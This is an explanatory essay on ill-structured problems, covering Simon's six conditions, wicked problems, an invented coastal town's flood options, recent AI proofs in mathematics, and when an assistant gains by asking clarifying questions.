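# Ill-structured problems and how AI assistants should handle them

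## What makes a problem ill-structured

An ill-structured problem is one in which the goal, the available options or the test of success is unsettled when work begins. In a well-structured problem, all three are settled from the start. A simple example is the sliding-tile puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order. From any starting position the player can reach 181,440 arrangements, no arrangement allows more than four moves, and the player can tell at a glance whether the puzzle is finished.

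A coastal town deciding how to deal with floods has a much less clearly defined problem. Its council can list a few things to build, but an engineer or a resident may propose another at any meeting. Nobody knows how high the sea will be in fifty years. Families on the lowest streets may want a wall so that they can stay, while their neighbours uphill may think it cheaper to pay them to leave. Because the two groups want different things, they can't settle whether the town chose correctly by inspecting the finished work.

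Psychologists, designers, planners and AI researchers use the distinction, and many treat it as a scale. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), for instance, sorts tasks along a continuum that the education researcher David Jonassen proposed in 2000. It runs from tasks with a clear goal and a known path to it, such as solving a quadratic equation, to tasks with ambiguous goals, several possible paths and an uncertain outcome.

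The scale measures structure, not difficulty. *Complex Cognition* (2026) notes that well-structured problems can be hard too. The tile puzzle, for example, becomes very hard in a larger frame. With twenty-four tiles in a five-by-five frame, the number of reachable arrangements has twenty-five digits, and finding a short solution takes ingenuity. The puzzle is still well-structured because the goal, the moves and the test are as definite as before.

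### Simon's six conditions

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, made the best-known attempt to say what this structure consists of. People usually define an ill-structured problem by what it lacks, so Simon began from the other side and listed what a problem would need in order to count as well-structured. The list relies on the notion of a problem space, the set of states, moves and goals that a solver considers. In plain words, the conditions are these:

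1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical procedure can carry it out.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every other state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The space can represent the moves, both the legal ones and any others that the solver might want to think about.
4. One or more problem spaces can hold any knowledge about the problem that the solver might acquire.
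5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects with complete accuracy how that world works and what each action does to it.
6. All of this holds in practice: the basic steps take a practicable amount of computing, and a practicable amount of search brings up the information they need.

The tile puzzle meets all of these conditions, or nearly does. From any given start, only half of the 362,880 arrangements of eight tiles and a gap can be reached. The short proof of this relies on counting swaps in the abstract, and it isn't in the list of arrangements and slides. A solver who finds the proof has used outside knowledge, and condition 4, read strictly, requires someone to have provided for that in advance. Simon raised the same difficulty about proving theorems in formal logic, which seems as orderly as any task. A mechanical checker can test a finished proof, but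 a person looking for one may reason about the logic from outside or borrow an analogy from an earlier theorem. If the definition of the problem has to list such resources beforehand, theorem proving is not well-structured for every solver.

Simon added two caveats to the list. A problem is well-structured to the extent that it has some or all of these characteristics, so there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Whether a problem meets the conditions also depends on who is solving it, because the solver's computing power and patience determine what is practicable.

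Chess illustrates how a problem's structure depends on the solver. In principle every position has a best move, but establishing it by calculation would mean following every line of play to the end of the game. No machine can do this, so chess programs use an approximate score instead. Programs played modestly in 1973 and now beat every human, but they still rely on an approximation. The large tile puzzle also requires a long search, but checking whether it has been solved takes little computation. Over a whole chess game, the opponent also does unexpected things, so the player has to keep redefining the problem. Simon therefore called chess well-structured in the small and ill-structured in the large.

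Herbert Simon came close to saying that the world contains no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. He concluded, optimistically, that AI would need no new kind of method to deal with ill-structured problems.

### Climate policy against the six conditions

Simon's example was an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test for a good design, and the possible materials range from wood to camel's hides. No drawing or scale model predicts everything that can happen in the finished building, such as doors sticking or foundations settling. Climate policy, the choice of measures to limit warming and adapt to its effects, is ill-structured in the same ways, though partly for different reasons.

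Global warming fails condition 1 because only part of the problem has a definite test of success. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C, and temperature records can show whether they have. That criterion leaves out who pays, how much growth poorer countries should forgo, and what to do if the cheapest route to the target means flooding a valley for hydropower. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* describes the preferred policies against global warming as economic, political, institutional, cultural, biological and ethical all at once. An analyst could combine these concerns into a single score, but people would dispute the weights, and no mechanical procedure settles that dispute.

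Condition 2 comes a little closer to being met. Integrated assessment models, the computer models that link climate physics to economics and society, offer a problem space, and the condition holds inside each model. But a real problem can involve events outside the model, including some that few people would have thought to list among the possible states of an energy system. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper on AI and planetary problems, gives the example of warmer seas that change which animals eat which, so that jellyfish multiply, clog the cooling intakes of coastal power plants and force the plants to shut down.

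The list of possible moves is also open-ended, so condition 3 fails. Carbon taxes, building codes and sea walls come to mind at once, but educating girls probably does not, even though Project Drawdown, an assessment of climate measures that Pérez-Ortiz cites, ranks it among the most effective ways to cut emissions. Current law doesn't limit the list either, since a government may consider a measure that the law forbids and then change the law.

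Dunn's example of worries about rising water in Florida's canals shows what goes wrong with condition 4 on a smaller scale. An analyst can write a linear equation relating the height of the water to the number of spillways and the level of the holding pools, which makes the problem look well-structured. But the equation leaves out residents' disagreements about how far the sea is rising, whether they should pay for the spillways, and how pure the recovered water must be to count as drinkable. Climate policy at large has the same weakness, because a court ruling or an argument about what people owe to future generations may change the choice without being the value of any variable in a model.

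Condition 5, which requires complete accuracy about cause and effect, is only partly met. Physicists know a great deal about the greenhouse effect. But feedbacks such as those from water vapour and clouds, according to Pérez-Ortiz, roughly double to triple the temperature response to emissions, so a modest error about feedbacks leads to a large error about warming. Human responses are even harder to predict. The same paper reports an estimate that self-driving technology lowers a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, and estimates that easier travel would increase the distance households drive by 2% to 47%. If emissions rise in step with distance, the net effect could be anywhere from a cut of about 19% to an increase of about 16%, so these estimates don't establish whether the technology would reduce emissions overall.

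Condition 6 requires the other five to hold in practice, so it fails when they do. It also raises a problem of timing, because some of the information a climate policy needs does not exist yet. No search today can find a record of how a new tax performed over thirty years. Simon noticed a mild form of this problem in the architect's work, where some information appears only late in the design.

More computing power and better data would reduce the failures under conditions 2 to 6, but they would do little for condition 1, where the problem is a lack of agreement. Some parts of climate policy are also better structured than others. Pérez-Ortiz points out that turning a wind farm's turbines to maximize their combined energy output is a task with a clear objective, stable boundaries and a result that an operator can measure. A solver can treat this task as well-structured even though climate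 policy as a whole is not.

### Wicked problems

In the same year, the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973) took a more pessimistic view of such questions in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They called the problems of social planning "wicked", meaning resistant to solution rather than evil, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of mathematics or chess. Of the ten properties they listed, three add to Simon's account, and several others restate that these problems lack features on his list: answers to a wicked problem are better or worse, never true or false, and nobody can write down the full set of possible solutions.

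A wicked problem has no stopping rule. Someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle stops when the numbers are in order, but a planner working on floods has no such end point and stops because the money, the time or the council's term of office has run out.

Every attempt to solve such a problem also has consequences. A player can slide a puzzle tile back, but a town that has demolished a street cannot return it to the people who lived there. Simon saw something similar in chess, where a move on the real board is final. But losing a chess game does not affect the next game, while a failed policy changes the conditions for the next policy.

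The parties also dispute what the problem is. Dunn gives air pollution as an example. On one account, the cause is owners pursuing profit. On another, it is industrial managers pursuing promotion, with equally severe pollution in socialist economies as evidence. On a third, it is consumers, who want powerful engines and air travel. Each account suggests its own remedy, so whoever states the problem has partly chosen the policy. Simon's architect also has to work out what the problem is, but with one client, whereas a planner hears from many people who each have their own statement of the problem and a stake in it.

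The word "wicked" has since spread far beyond planning, and critics think it has lost most of its meaning in the process. Arrhenius and Roussos point out in *The wicked, wicked problems* that people have applied it to corporate strategy, software design, urban poverty and climate change. Every social problem counts as wicked if the ten properties are read broadly, but almost none does on a narrow reading. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* supports the narrow reading with a survey in which policy experts saw few, if any, problems with all the attributes. *Problematizing 'wickedness'* rejects the concept outright, on philosophical and practical grounds.

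Arrhenius and Roussos also object to the picture of science behind the term. Natural scientists, too, face questions that are hard to define and lack a clear test. Social scientists have learned much since 1973 about which policies work, for example through the field experiments on poverty for which Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared a Nobel prize in 2019. Rittel and Webber therefore seem too pessimistic in claiming that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail.

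The experiments counter only part of Rittel and Webber's argument, though. A trial can show which programme lifts more families out of poverty, but not how much everyone else should pay for it, so their remark that equity has no objective definition still stands. The criticism does weaken the case for using "wicked" as a strict category, but the individual properties are easier to defend. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* similarly concludes that the concept is of little use for strict sorting, but that the presence or absence of particular attributes still helps in understanding a problem.

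### A town with three options

An invented town can make these differences concrete; its figures are invented too. It has 4,000 homes on a low stretch of coast, and the sea reaches the lowest streets more often than it used to. The council sees three options:

- **WALL**: raise the sea wall.
- **BUYOUT**: buy out the lowest streets and restore the marsh that once lay there.
- **STAGED**: improve roads and flood warnings now, and decide on a wall in 2040.

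WALL protects the homes behind it from floods up to the wall's height, which the town must choose before it knows how far the sea will rise. BUYOUT permanently moves people out of danger but breaks up a neighbourhood. STAGED lets the town decide about the wall later, when it knows more, but the lowest streets keep flooding in the meantime.

The mayor, who has to recommend one of these to the council, asks an AI assistant, "What should we do about the flooding?" The assistant runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers requests in words. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as search or code, so it could look up tide records or calculate costs before replying.

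### What is missing, and who could supply it

The mayor's request leaves out a lot of information, some of which the mayor already knows. For example, the town may have a borrowing limit, or the national government may have promised to pay half the cost of a wall. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the assistant needs and the user could supply. A single question may be enough to get the missing information.

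Simon's architect works partly in this way, learning the size of the family and the budget from the client. But Simon adds that the design goals are still quite incomplete after that whole conversation, so more must be missing than details the client left unsaid.

Nobody yet knows some other facts, such as how high the sea will be in 2060 or how many households would accept an offer for their homes. A survey could give a fair estimate of the number of households within months, but nobody can measure the 2060 sea level until then. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

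A problem can also be ill-structured because people disagree or are undecided about what matters, and no further fact would resolve this. Residents may accept the same forecasts and still differ over whether keeping a neighbourhood together is worth a higher tax. The mayor may also be undecided, having never had to weigh one against the other. In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head examined climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, three debates in which scientific knowledge is central. They concluded that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information there is, which is what one would expect if such disputes are partly about values.

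Policy scholars looking for an alternative to "wicked" have arrived at a similar division between facts and values. Pérez-Ortiz sorts problems by whether people understand the causes and whether they agree on objectives. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarises a review by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco that uses system complexity and stakeholder divergence instead. In its examples from the Covid-19 pandemic, allocating hospital resources meant analysing a complex system but caused comparatively little dispute over aims, whereas remote-work policies involved a manageable system but a good deal of dispute. The two schemes do not match exactly, since ANZSOG counts differences in knowledge and power as divergence, along with differences in values. Neither covers details that a user forgot to mention,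 because both describe the problem itself and not a person's request for help with it.

The same remark can hide any of these gaps. Suppose the mayor adds that the wall is too expensive. If the mayor has a borrowing limit in mind, the assistant can ask what it is. If no builder has given a price, asking the mayor will produce only a guess, and the town needs an estimate. If everyone knows the price but the council members disagree about what the lowest streets are worth to the town, another estimate won't settle the disagreement, and somebody has to decide.

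Questions of fact and value are not always easy to separate. Arrhenius and Roussos point to equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. How to model it is a technical question, but the answer affects results that matter morally and politically. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an engineer recommends a height for the town's wall. The recommended height depends on both the record of past floods, which is a matter of fact, and how much risk the families behind the wall should live with, which is a matter of value.

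## Simon's argument that AI needs no new methods, and the objections

Simon's optimism about AI rests on an account of how people handle problems like the mayor's. They usually turn such a problem, piece by piece, into smaller problems they know how to solve, rather than solving it as given. Simon argued that if a program could do the same with processes AI researchers already understood, ill-structured problems would require no new kind of method.

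### Preparing a problem for a solver

Simon used the General Problem Solver as his standard solver, a program he developed with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. Before it can start, someone has to give it five things: a description or test of the goal, a vocabulary for describing states, a set of moves, a list of possible differences between states, and a table showing which moves reduce which differences. In the tile puzzle, one difference might be that tile 1 is two squares from its corner. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a move that reduces the difference, and repeats.

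The mayor's question about flooding supplies none of the five, so somebody has to prepare it first. Simon thought the same was true of most problems. A critic could object that the preparation takes all the intelligence and the program only does the clerical work afterwards. Newell and Simon answered that, if this were so, a person who worked through several puzzles of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, because the preparation would already be done for the rest. Their answer shows that solving takes effort too, but it doesn't explain how anyone prepares a problem, which Simon granted takes much of the effort.

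Newell had described ill-structured problems as those for which only "weak" methods are available. Weak methods, such as producing candidates and testing each one, apply to almost any problem but guarantee little, whereas a strong method, such as the quadratic formula, uses detailed knowledge of one kind of problem to guarantee an answer. Simon left open which kind of method would be adequate and concentrated on where a problem's structure comes from.

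### The architect, the battleship and the chess program

Simon's architect learns little from the client, and will multiply even the stated budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a limit. But the task of designing a house brings to mind matters to settle early, such as the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame. The architect breaks each of these down further, and divides the house itself into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring.

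When the architect reaches the heating, he or she draws on memory or a handbook for that part's requirements, such as keeping the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and for the options, such as different fuels and ways of distributing the heat. The problem is now fairly well structured, and an engineer can calculate whether a design meets the requirements. Simon was following Walter Reitman, who had studied a composer writing a fugue. At the start, almost the only requirement was that the piece should be a fugue, and the composer generated the others along the way.

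Simon described this process as two alternating mechanisms. A problem solver works within the immediate problem space, which holds the current goals, limits, specifications and ways of generating options. A "noticing and evoking" mechanism recognises something familiar in that space, or in a drawing or scale model, and retrieves related knowledge from long-term memory. It can interrupt the solver to introduce this knowledge, which changes the problem. Gathering everything relevant at the outset would not avoid the alternation, because the solver can use only a few pieces of information at a time and would still have to find the right one when it was needed.

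The same pattern appears in organisations. Simon quoted a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord set out the speed, range, armament and armour in general terms, and the Director of Naval Construction drew up alternative designs and estimated their size and cost. The engineers then placed the engines and funnels, the ordnance department placed the guns and magazines, and other departments dealt with torpedoes, electricity, boats and wireless. About fourteen departments took part. Here the long-term memory consisted of people, and consulting a department was the equivalent of "evoking". Each department had a fairly well-structured task, although the process as a whole met none of Simon's six conditions.

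A chess program can also work this way. Simon's simplified version has a store of rules that link patterns on the board to moves worth considering, an evaluator that looks ahead from each suggested move, and a routine that updates the board after the opponent replies. Any one position calls up only a few of the rules, and choosing among the moves they suggest is a well-structured task. The opponent's reply then calls up different rules and gives the program a different task, so the game as a whole can still be ill-structured.

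Simon concluded from these cases that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in how much knowledge might become relevant. If so, methods that can handle large, apparently well-structured problems should extend to ill-structured ones.

### Faults in working one part at a time

Simon expected the process to go wrong in three ways. The solver may neglect the connections between parts. It may unknowingly break an earlier requirement while working on a later part. And some requirements may never come to mind.

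All three could happen to the town. Suppose an engineer sets the height of a new sea wall, and a colleague later designs the street drains. The wall stops rainwater from running off to the sea, so the drains need pumps, and neither planned for the connection. The pumps raise the cost above the borrowing limit the mayor gave at the first meeting. Nobody thinks to ask whether wheelchair users can still reach the beach.

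Good organisation reduces these risks. Simon recommended dividing the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible and fixing some overall requirements early. The navy also held round-table conferences where departments settled their conflicts. The order of work still affects the result. An architect who begins with the façade will tend to produce a different house from one who begins with the rooms.

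Simon found one component missing from the programs of his day, a very large memory whose contents could be recalled and change the problem. Language models have such a memory. They learn from far more text than anyone could read, and a few words about coastal flooding can bring up tide gates, insurance and planning law. Simon expected a designer to organize this memory deliberately, for instance as a network of labelled lists. A language model's knowledge is instead spread over billions of numbers adjusted by training, in a layout nobody chose. People can reasonably disagree about whether that makes it a new kind of mechanism. It does the job Simon gave to noticing and evoking, but researchers in 1973 didn't know how to build it. Simon was closer to right about which parts a system would need than about the extent to which AI already had them.

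There are also reasons to expect language models to share the faults. A model with a large memory may still fail to recall the right item when it needs it. It might explain correctly, when asked, that a sea wall can trap rainwater, but still leave drainage out of its plan for a wall. Forgetting should be less of a danger than it was for Simon's solver, because a language model can draw on the whole conversation at each step, up to a length limit. But it still has to apply the borrowing limit when it adds the pumps. An agent on a long job may also have to continue from a summary of its earlier work, and it then loses any requirement that the summary omits.

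These reasons are not measured evidence, but someone could test them directly by stating the borrowing limit in the first message, taking the assistant through a dozen design decisions, and checking whether the final plan still fits the limit. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports a related weakness. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT's 5.6 Pro model, it often admitted that it had no answer but offered a reduction to a narrower, more precise question. This seemed promising until it had happened five times with no obvious progress. Simon's architect also works by turning a vague problem into narrower ones. In Gowers's conversations, each step looked sensible, but the steps did not lead to a solution.

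### Objections from the study of design

In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, the psychologist Vinod Goel (1992) compared the two kinds of problem using sixteen records of people thinking aloud as they worked, twelve on design and four on puzzles. He reported detailed results for three designers and two puzzle solvers. One of the designers, an architect, had to design an automated post office for the Berkeley campus. The puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5.

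In the right-hand column of that sum, 5 plus 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries to the next column. Explicit deductions like this accounted for 41% of the puzzle solvers' statements but only 1.3% of the designers'. Most of the designers' statements seemed to come from memories they adapted to the case or from looser kinds of inference.

Goel traced the difference to the rules. A player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, because the rules define the game. But many of the limits on a design are negotiable, so an architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still doing design. Goel's designers tried to change the brief and the client's expectations to suit what they already knew how to do, which in a puzzle would amount to refusing the task.

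The parts also fitted together differently. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them, or 7.4%. One puzzle solver worked with six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20%. In the puzzle, a carried digit always affects the next column, whereas a designer can often choose which connections to consider. Goel thought this freedom was why a design with so many parts remains manageable. It also allows designers to overlook connections, which was Simon's worry.

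Five people are a small basis for a general claim. The designers were professionals who worked for two or three hours, while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates, so expertise may account for some of the gap. Goel himself raised a larger difficulty for his case. He found the two kinds of problem hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves, where researchers usually define a problem space, and saw the differences only in the broader pattern of the work. Simon's claim was about the basic processes, so both could be right.

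In *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (2006), the design researcher Kees Dorst criticized Simon's reasoning. Simon argued that because no sharp boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, the same methods work on both. But two kinds of thing can differ without a sharp boundary between them, as hills and mountains do. Dorst also found the argument circular. Simon says that the architect's problem soon becomes well structured as memory supplies what is missing. According to Dorst, nothing in the example shows this, and Simon is merely restating his assumption that people can solve only well-structured problems.

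The charge of circularity is partly fair. Simon did describe a mechanism for the conversion, and the battleship is some evidence that large design projects proceed as he said. But an official's account of which department spoke to which does little to show how any engineer decided what the task was. The noticing and evoking mechanism has the same gap, because Simon explains that it retrieves what is relevant but not, in any detail, how it identifies what is relevant.

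Dorst's alternative starts from an earlier study with Nigel Cross, in which designers developed the problem and the solution together, moving back and forth between them until the two matched. On this account, there may never be a fixed problem for a solver to convert. Dorst adds an example from the management scholar Armand Hatchuel. Friends who want to see a good film on Saturday night can search the listings. If they decide to have a party instead, they must first work out what sort of party they mean, find out what they need to learn, and agree on a way of deciding.

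According to Dorst, design becomes hard when requirements are each valid but can't all be met together. A product may have to stay in place to do its job yet take up no room at other times. A fold-down bed meets both demands because its designer stopped treating a bed as an object of one fixed shape. Simon could answer that the new idea still came from memory. That's possible, but it doesn't explain why this idea came up or how the designer knew it resolved the conflict. Dorst doesn't explain this in detail either, and calls the proposal a "fledgling theory".

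In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, the psychologist Stephen Reed (2016) reexamined Simon's claim after four decades of further research. He compared puzzles, insight puzzles, classroom problems and design problems on three processes: representing the problem, recalling a familiar pattern, and searching for a solution. Reed agreed with Simon that the same principles cover all of them, but added that they apply differently as problems become less structured. That qualification is compatible with most of Goel's findings. It also matters in practice, because a system may have all the right processes and still be poor at the work that dominates ill-structured problems, such as renegotiating a limit or deciding when a design is good enough.

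### AI's record in mathematics

Mathematics provides a test of one part of Simon's argument. He noted that the automatic provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems because their search spaces were enormous. People said such programs lacked ingenuity, and Simon replied that ingenuity generally means stepping outside the original problem space.

Language models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed by another polynomial map. In August OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a coloured line. With two colours, any six points must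 contain a triangle of a single colour. The new proof shows that the number of points needed to guarantee such a triangle grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases.

Gowers, writing a few days later, called the ten results extraordinarily impressive and noted that almost all of the most famous ones were examples or counterexamples, in which the solver has to find a single object with the right properties. He doubted that the models had a special talent for finding examples. They know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts before one succeeds. These strengths help with some ways of finding an example, such as running through the standard cases or choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works. Other ways, such as making a guess, diagnosing what is wrong with it and guessing again, depend on judging whether an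 approach is making progress.

Gowers calls this judgement a "nose". If a proof takes thirty steps and each step has ten possible continuations, there are 10³⁰ paths to try, but a solver who can reliably discard all but two continuations at each step has only about a billion. In August Gowers thought the models did not yet have this ability to the degree that humans do, and he saw two possible reasons. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains few examples of how to recognise one. And a system that can run a huge search has less need to learn which paths to avoid.

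He expected rapid change, and it came. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, had been open since 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns infinitely many cases, so no single example could prove it. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that only weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem was beyond current AI and suggested that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

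Simon thought such a problem would take a vast memory and a long search, and much about this proof fits that account. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He likens Claude's approach to that of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far deeper than a person could. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, passes on a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, describes the Jacobian result similarly, as learned intuition combined with extensive search.

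The proof doesn't show whether Claude has the "nose" that Gowers found lacking. Alpöge worked with the model for months and may have done some of the pruning by choosing which directions to pursue. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not say how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but suspected some of both. Other results needed far less guidance. Torres cites a comparison with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

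### The value of a definite test

All of these problems had a clear way to check a solution, which the town's problem lacks. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

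With a checker like this, a system can fail many times and still find a right answer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a system makes 5,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is over 99%, and a perfect checker will find it. Without any test, an attempt picked at random still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, however many there are to choose from. With a fallible judge, the odds fall in between. If the judge accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it will pass about five right answers and fifty wrong ones, so a random pick from those will be right about one time in eleven.

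Producing candidates and testing each one is a weak method in Newell's sense, and AI has shown how much it can achieve when a well-informed system produces the candidates and the test is reliable. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, their reach depends less on the size of the search than on whether a test exists.

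The mechanical test covers only part of the work, even in mathematics. A computer can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but experts in Lean and number theory first had to judge whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. They were doing the preparation that Simon described, and mathematicians had already spent 150 years making the question more precise.

A proof can also pass the test and fall short of what mathematicians want from it. Persiflage tells students that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres notes, and checking the proof does not explain it. Alpöge and Claude had produced a shorter argument in August, a paper of nearly 100 pages on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, but a Stanford geometer told Quanta Magazine that it was very poorly written. Unlike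 proving the Riemann hypothesis, explaining the proof well has no definite test, because readers differ in what they know and in what they would count as an explanation.

Someone also has to choose the problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) use Simon's distinction to argue that science often advances by finding a problem. They add that experienced researchers report AI often falls short at this. Their article grew out of a workshop in December 2025, so it predates the 2026 results in mathematics. One small counterexample is Anthropic's report in August that Claude, asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, failed but produced a new result on a related question. But that question also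 had a checkable answer, and two mathematicians at the company examined the work to understand what it added.

Simon partly answered the problem of the missing test. His architect never needs one test for the whole house, because memory supplies a requirement for each part as the work reaches it. This works for the heating, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between requirements, such as those on the battleship, where the departments could not all have the best possible arrangement within the limits set. The navy resolved those conflicts by bargaining around a table and then sending the design to a board with the authority to accept it.

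The town has only three options, so searching faster would not help the council choose. An engineer can check whether a wall of a given height would have held back last winter's flood, and a model could check a thousand designs, but those checks would not show whether the families on the lowest streets should stay. Simon may still be right that a system needs no new kind of mechanism to work on such a question, but AI's success in mathematics is not evidence for this, because checking a proof doesn't require weighing one person's interests against another's.

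## When to ask, assume or go ahead with an incomplete request

The town's assistant has to decide how to handle the mayor's one-sentence request about the flooding before it can weigh anyone's interests. It can ask the mayor for the missing information, or it can fill the gaps itself and state its assumptions, for instance by writing at the top of its report that it assumed a borrowing limit of $20 million. If it fills the gaps without saying so, the mayor may read forty pages before finding out that the recommended wall costs twice what the town can borrow.

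Every question takes up the user's time, even when asking seems like the safest choice. An assistant that asks about everything leaves the user to do the work they wanted help with.

### The value of a question

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the assistant has misread the request, perhaps by planning for the next fifty years when the mayor wanted something to announce before winter. A wrong report wastes 10 hours, so going ahead wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 hours on average. Asking takes half an hour, so it saves 3.5 hours on average if the answer clears up the misunderstanding. If the chance of misreading is below 5%, asking no longer saves time, because going ahead wastes less than half an hour on average.

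Asking saves less time if the answer may not help. If the mayor's reply cleared up a misreading only half the time, asking would save 1.5 hours on average, and the break-even point would rise from 5% to 10%.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it for an assistant roughly as follows:

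$$V = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,o]\right]-\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

Here $U(y)$ is how good an outcome $y$ is for the user, $h$ is the conversation so far, and $o$ is the user's answer. For the first term, the assistant picks the best response to each answer it might get and averages over the answers. The second term is the best it can do without asking. The assistant still has to subtract the burden of asking from the result.

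By this measure, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant doesn't know what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more than the food.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates whether a question is worth asking before it asks. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to possible questions and estimates how much each reply would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the estimated benefit, minus a penalty for asking, is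 greater than that of acting at once. In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

By the same calculation, the assistant should sometimes skip the question. Suppose it can send the mayor a one-page outline, and a wrong outline wastes only an hour. With the same 40% chance of misreading, going ahead wastes 24 minutes on average, less than the half hour a question takes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar situation by letting simulated users correct an answer after seeing it. Their assistant then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, whereas the other methods they compared needed more.

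Answering an agent's question may keep a person from helping with other tasks. Unlike most work on the subject, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, and it points out that the person stays free to help with other tasks if the agent searches further for a missing fact. The town's borrowing limit may be in its published budget, so an agent could look there before asking the mayor. It could also work on the tide records while it waited for the mayor to reply.

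### When nobody holds the answer

The calculation works for a question about the borrowing limit because the mayor knows the limit. A question about the sea level in 2060 correctly gets no value under the formula, because the mayor's guess would not prevent a wrong report.

The formula doesn't work when values are unsettled. An undecided mayor who is asked whether saving the neighbourhood is worth a higher tax may give one answer now and a different one next week. The assistant can't have a 40% chance of misreading the mayor's view if the mayor hasn't formed one yet. The formula also uses the same $U$ in both terms. If the question changes what the mayor wants, the two terms measure success by different standards, and the difference between them is no longer meaningful.

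Apart from the time and effort it takes, an ordinary question can't make the expected result worse, because a sensible assistant can ignore an unhelpful answer. But when a question helps to form a preference, its wording can also influence that preference. For example, "Would you raise taxes to save the neighbourhood?" and "Would you raise taxes to keep families in a flood zone?" may push the mayor in opposite directions.

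*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a paper on creative tools, separates three cases: preferences the user has not fully formed, details that remain open, and decisions the user has made but not communicated. Similar-looking buttons and prompts may be used for any of the three, and current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) partly models users who don't yet know what they want. Its simulated users start with a general direction that becomes specific only when the assistant mentions a relevant option. But their possible preferences are fixed in advance, and they never abandon one they have discovered. The paper acknowledges that real users may form their intentions entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

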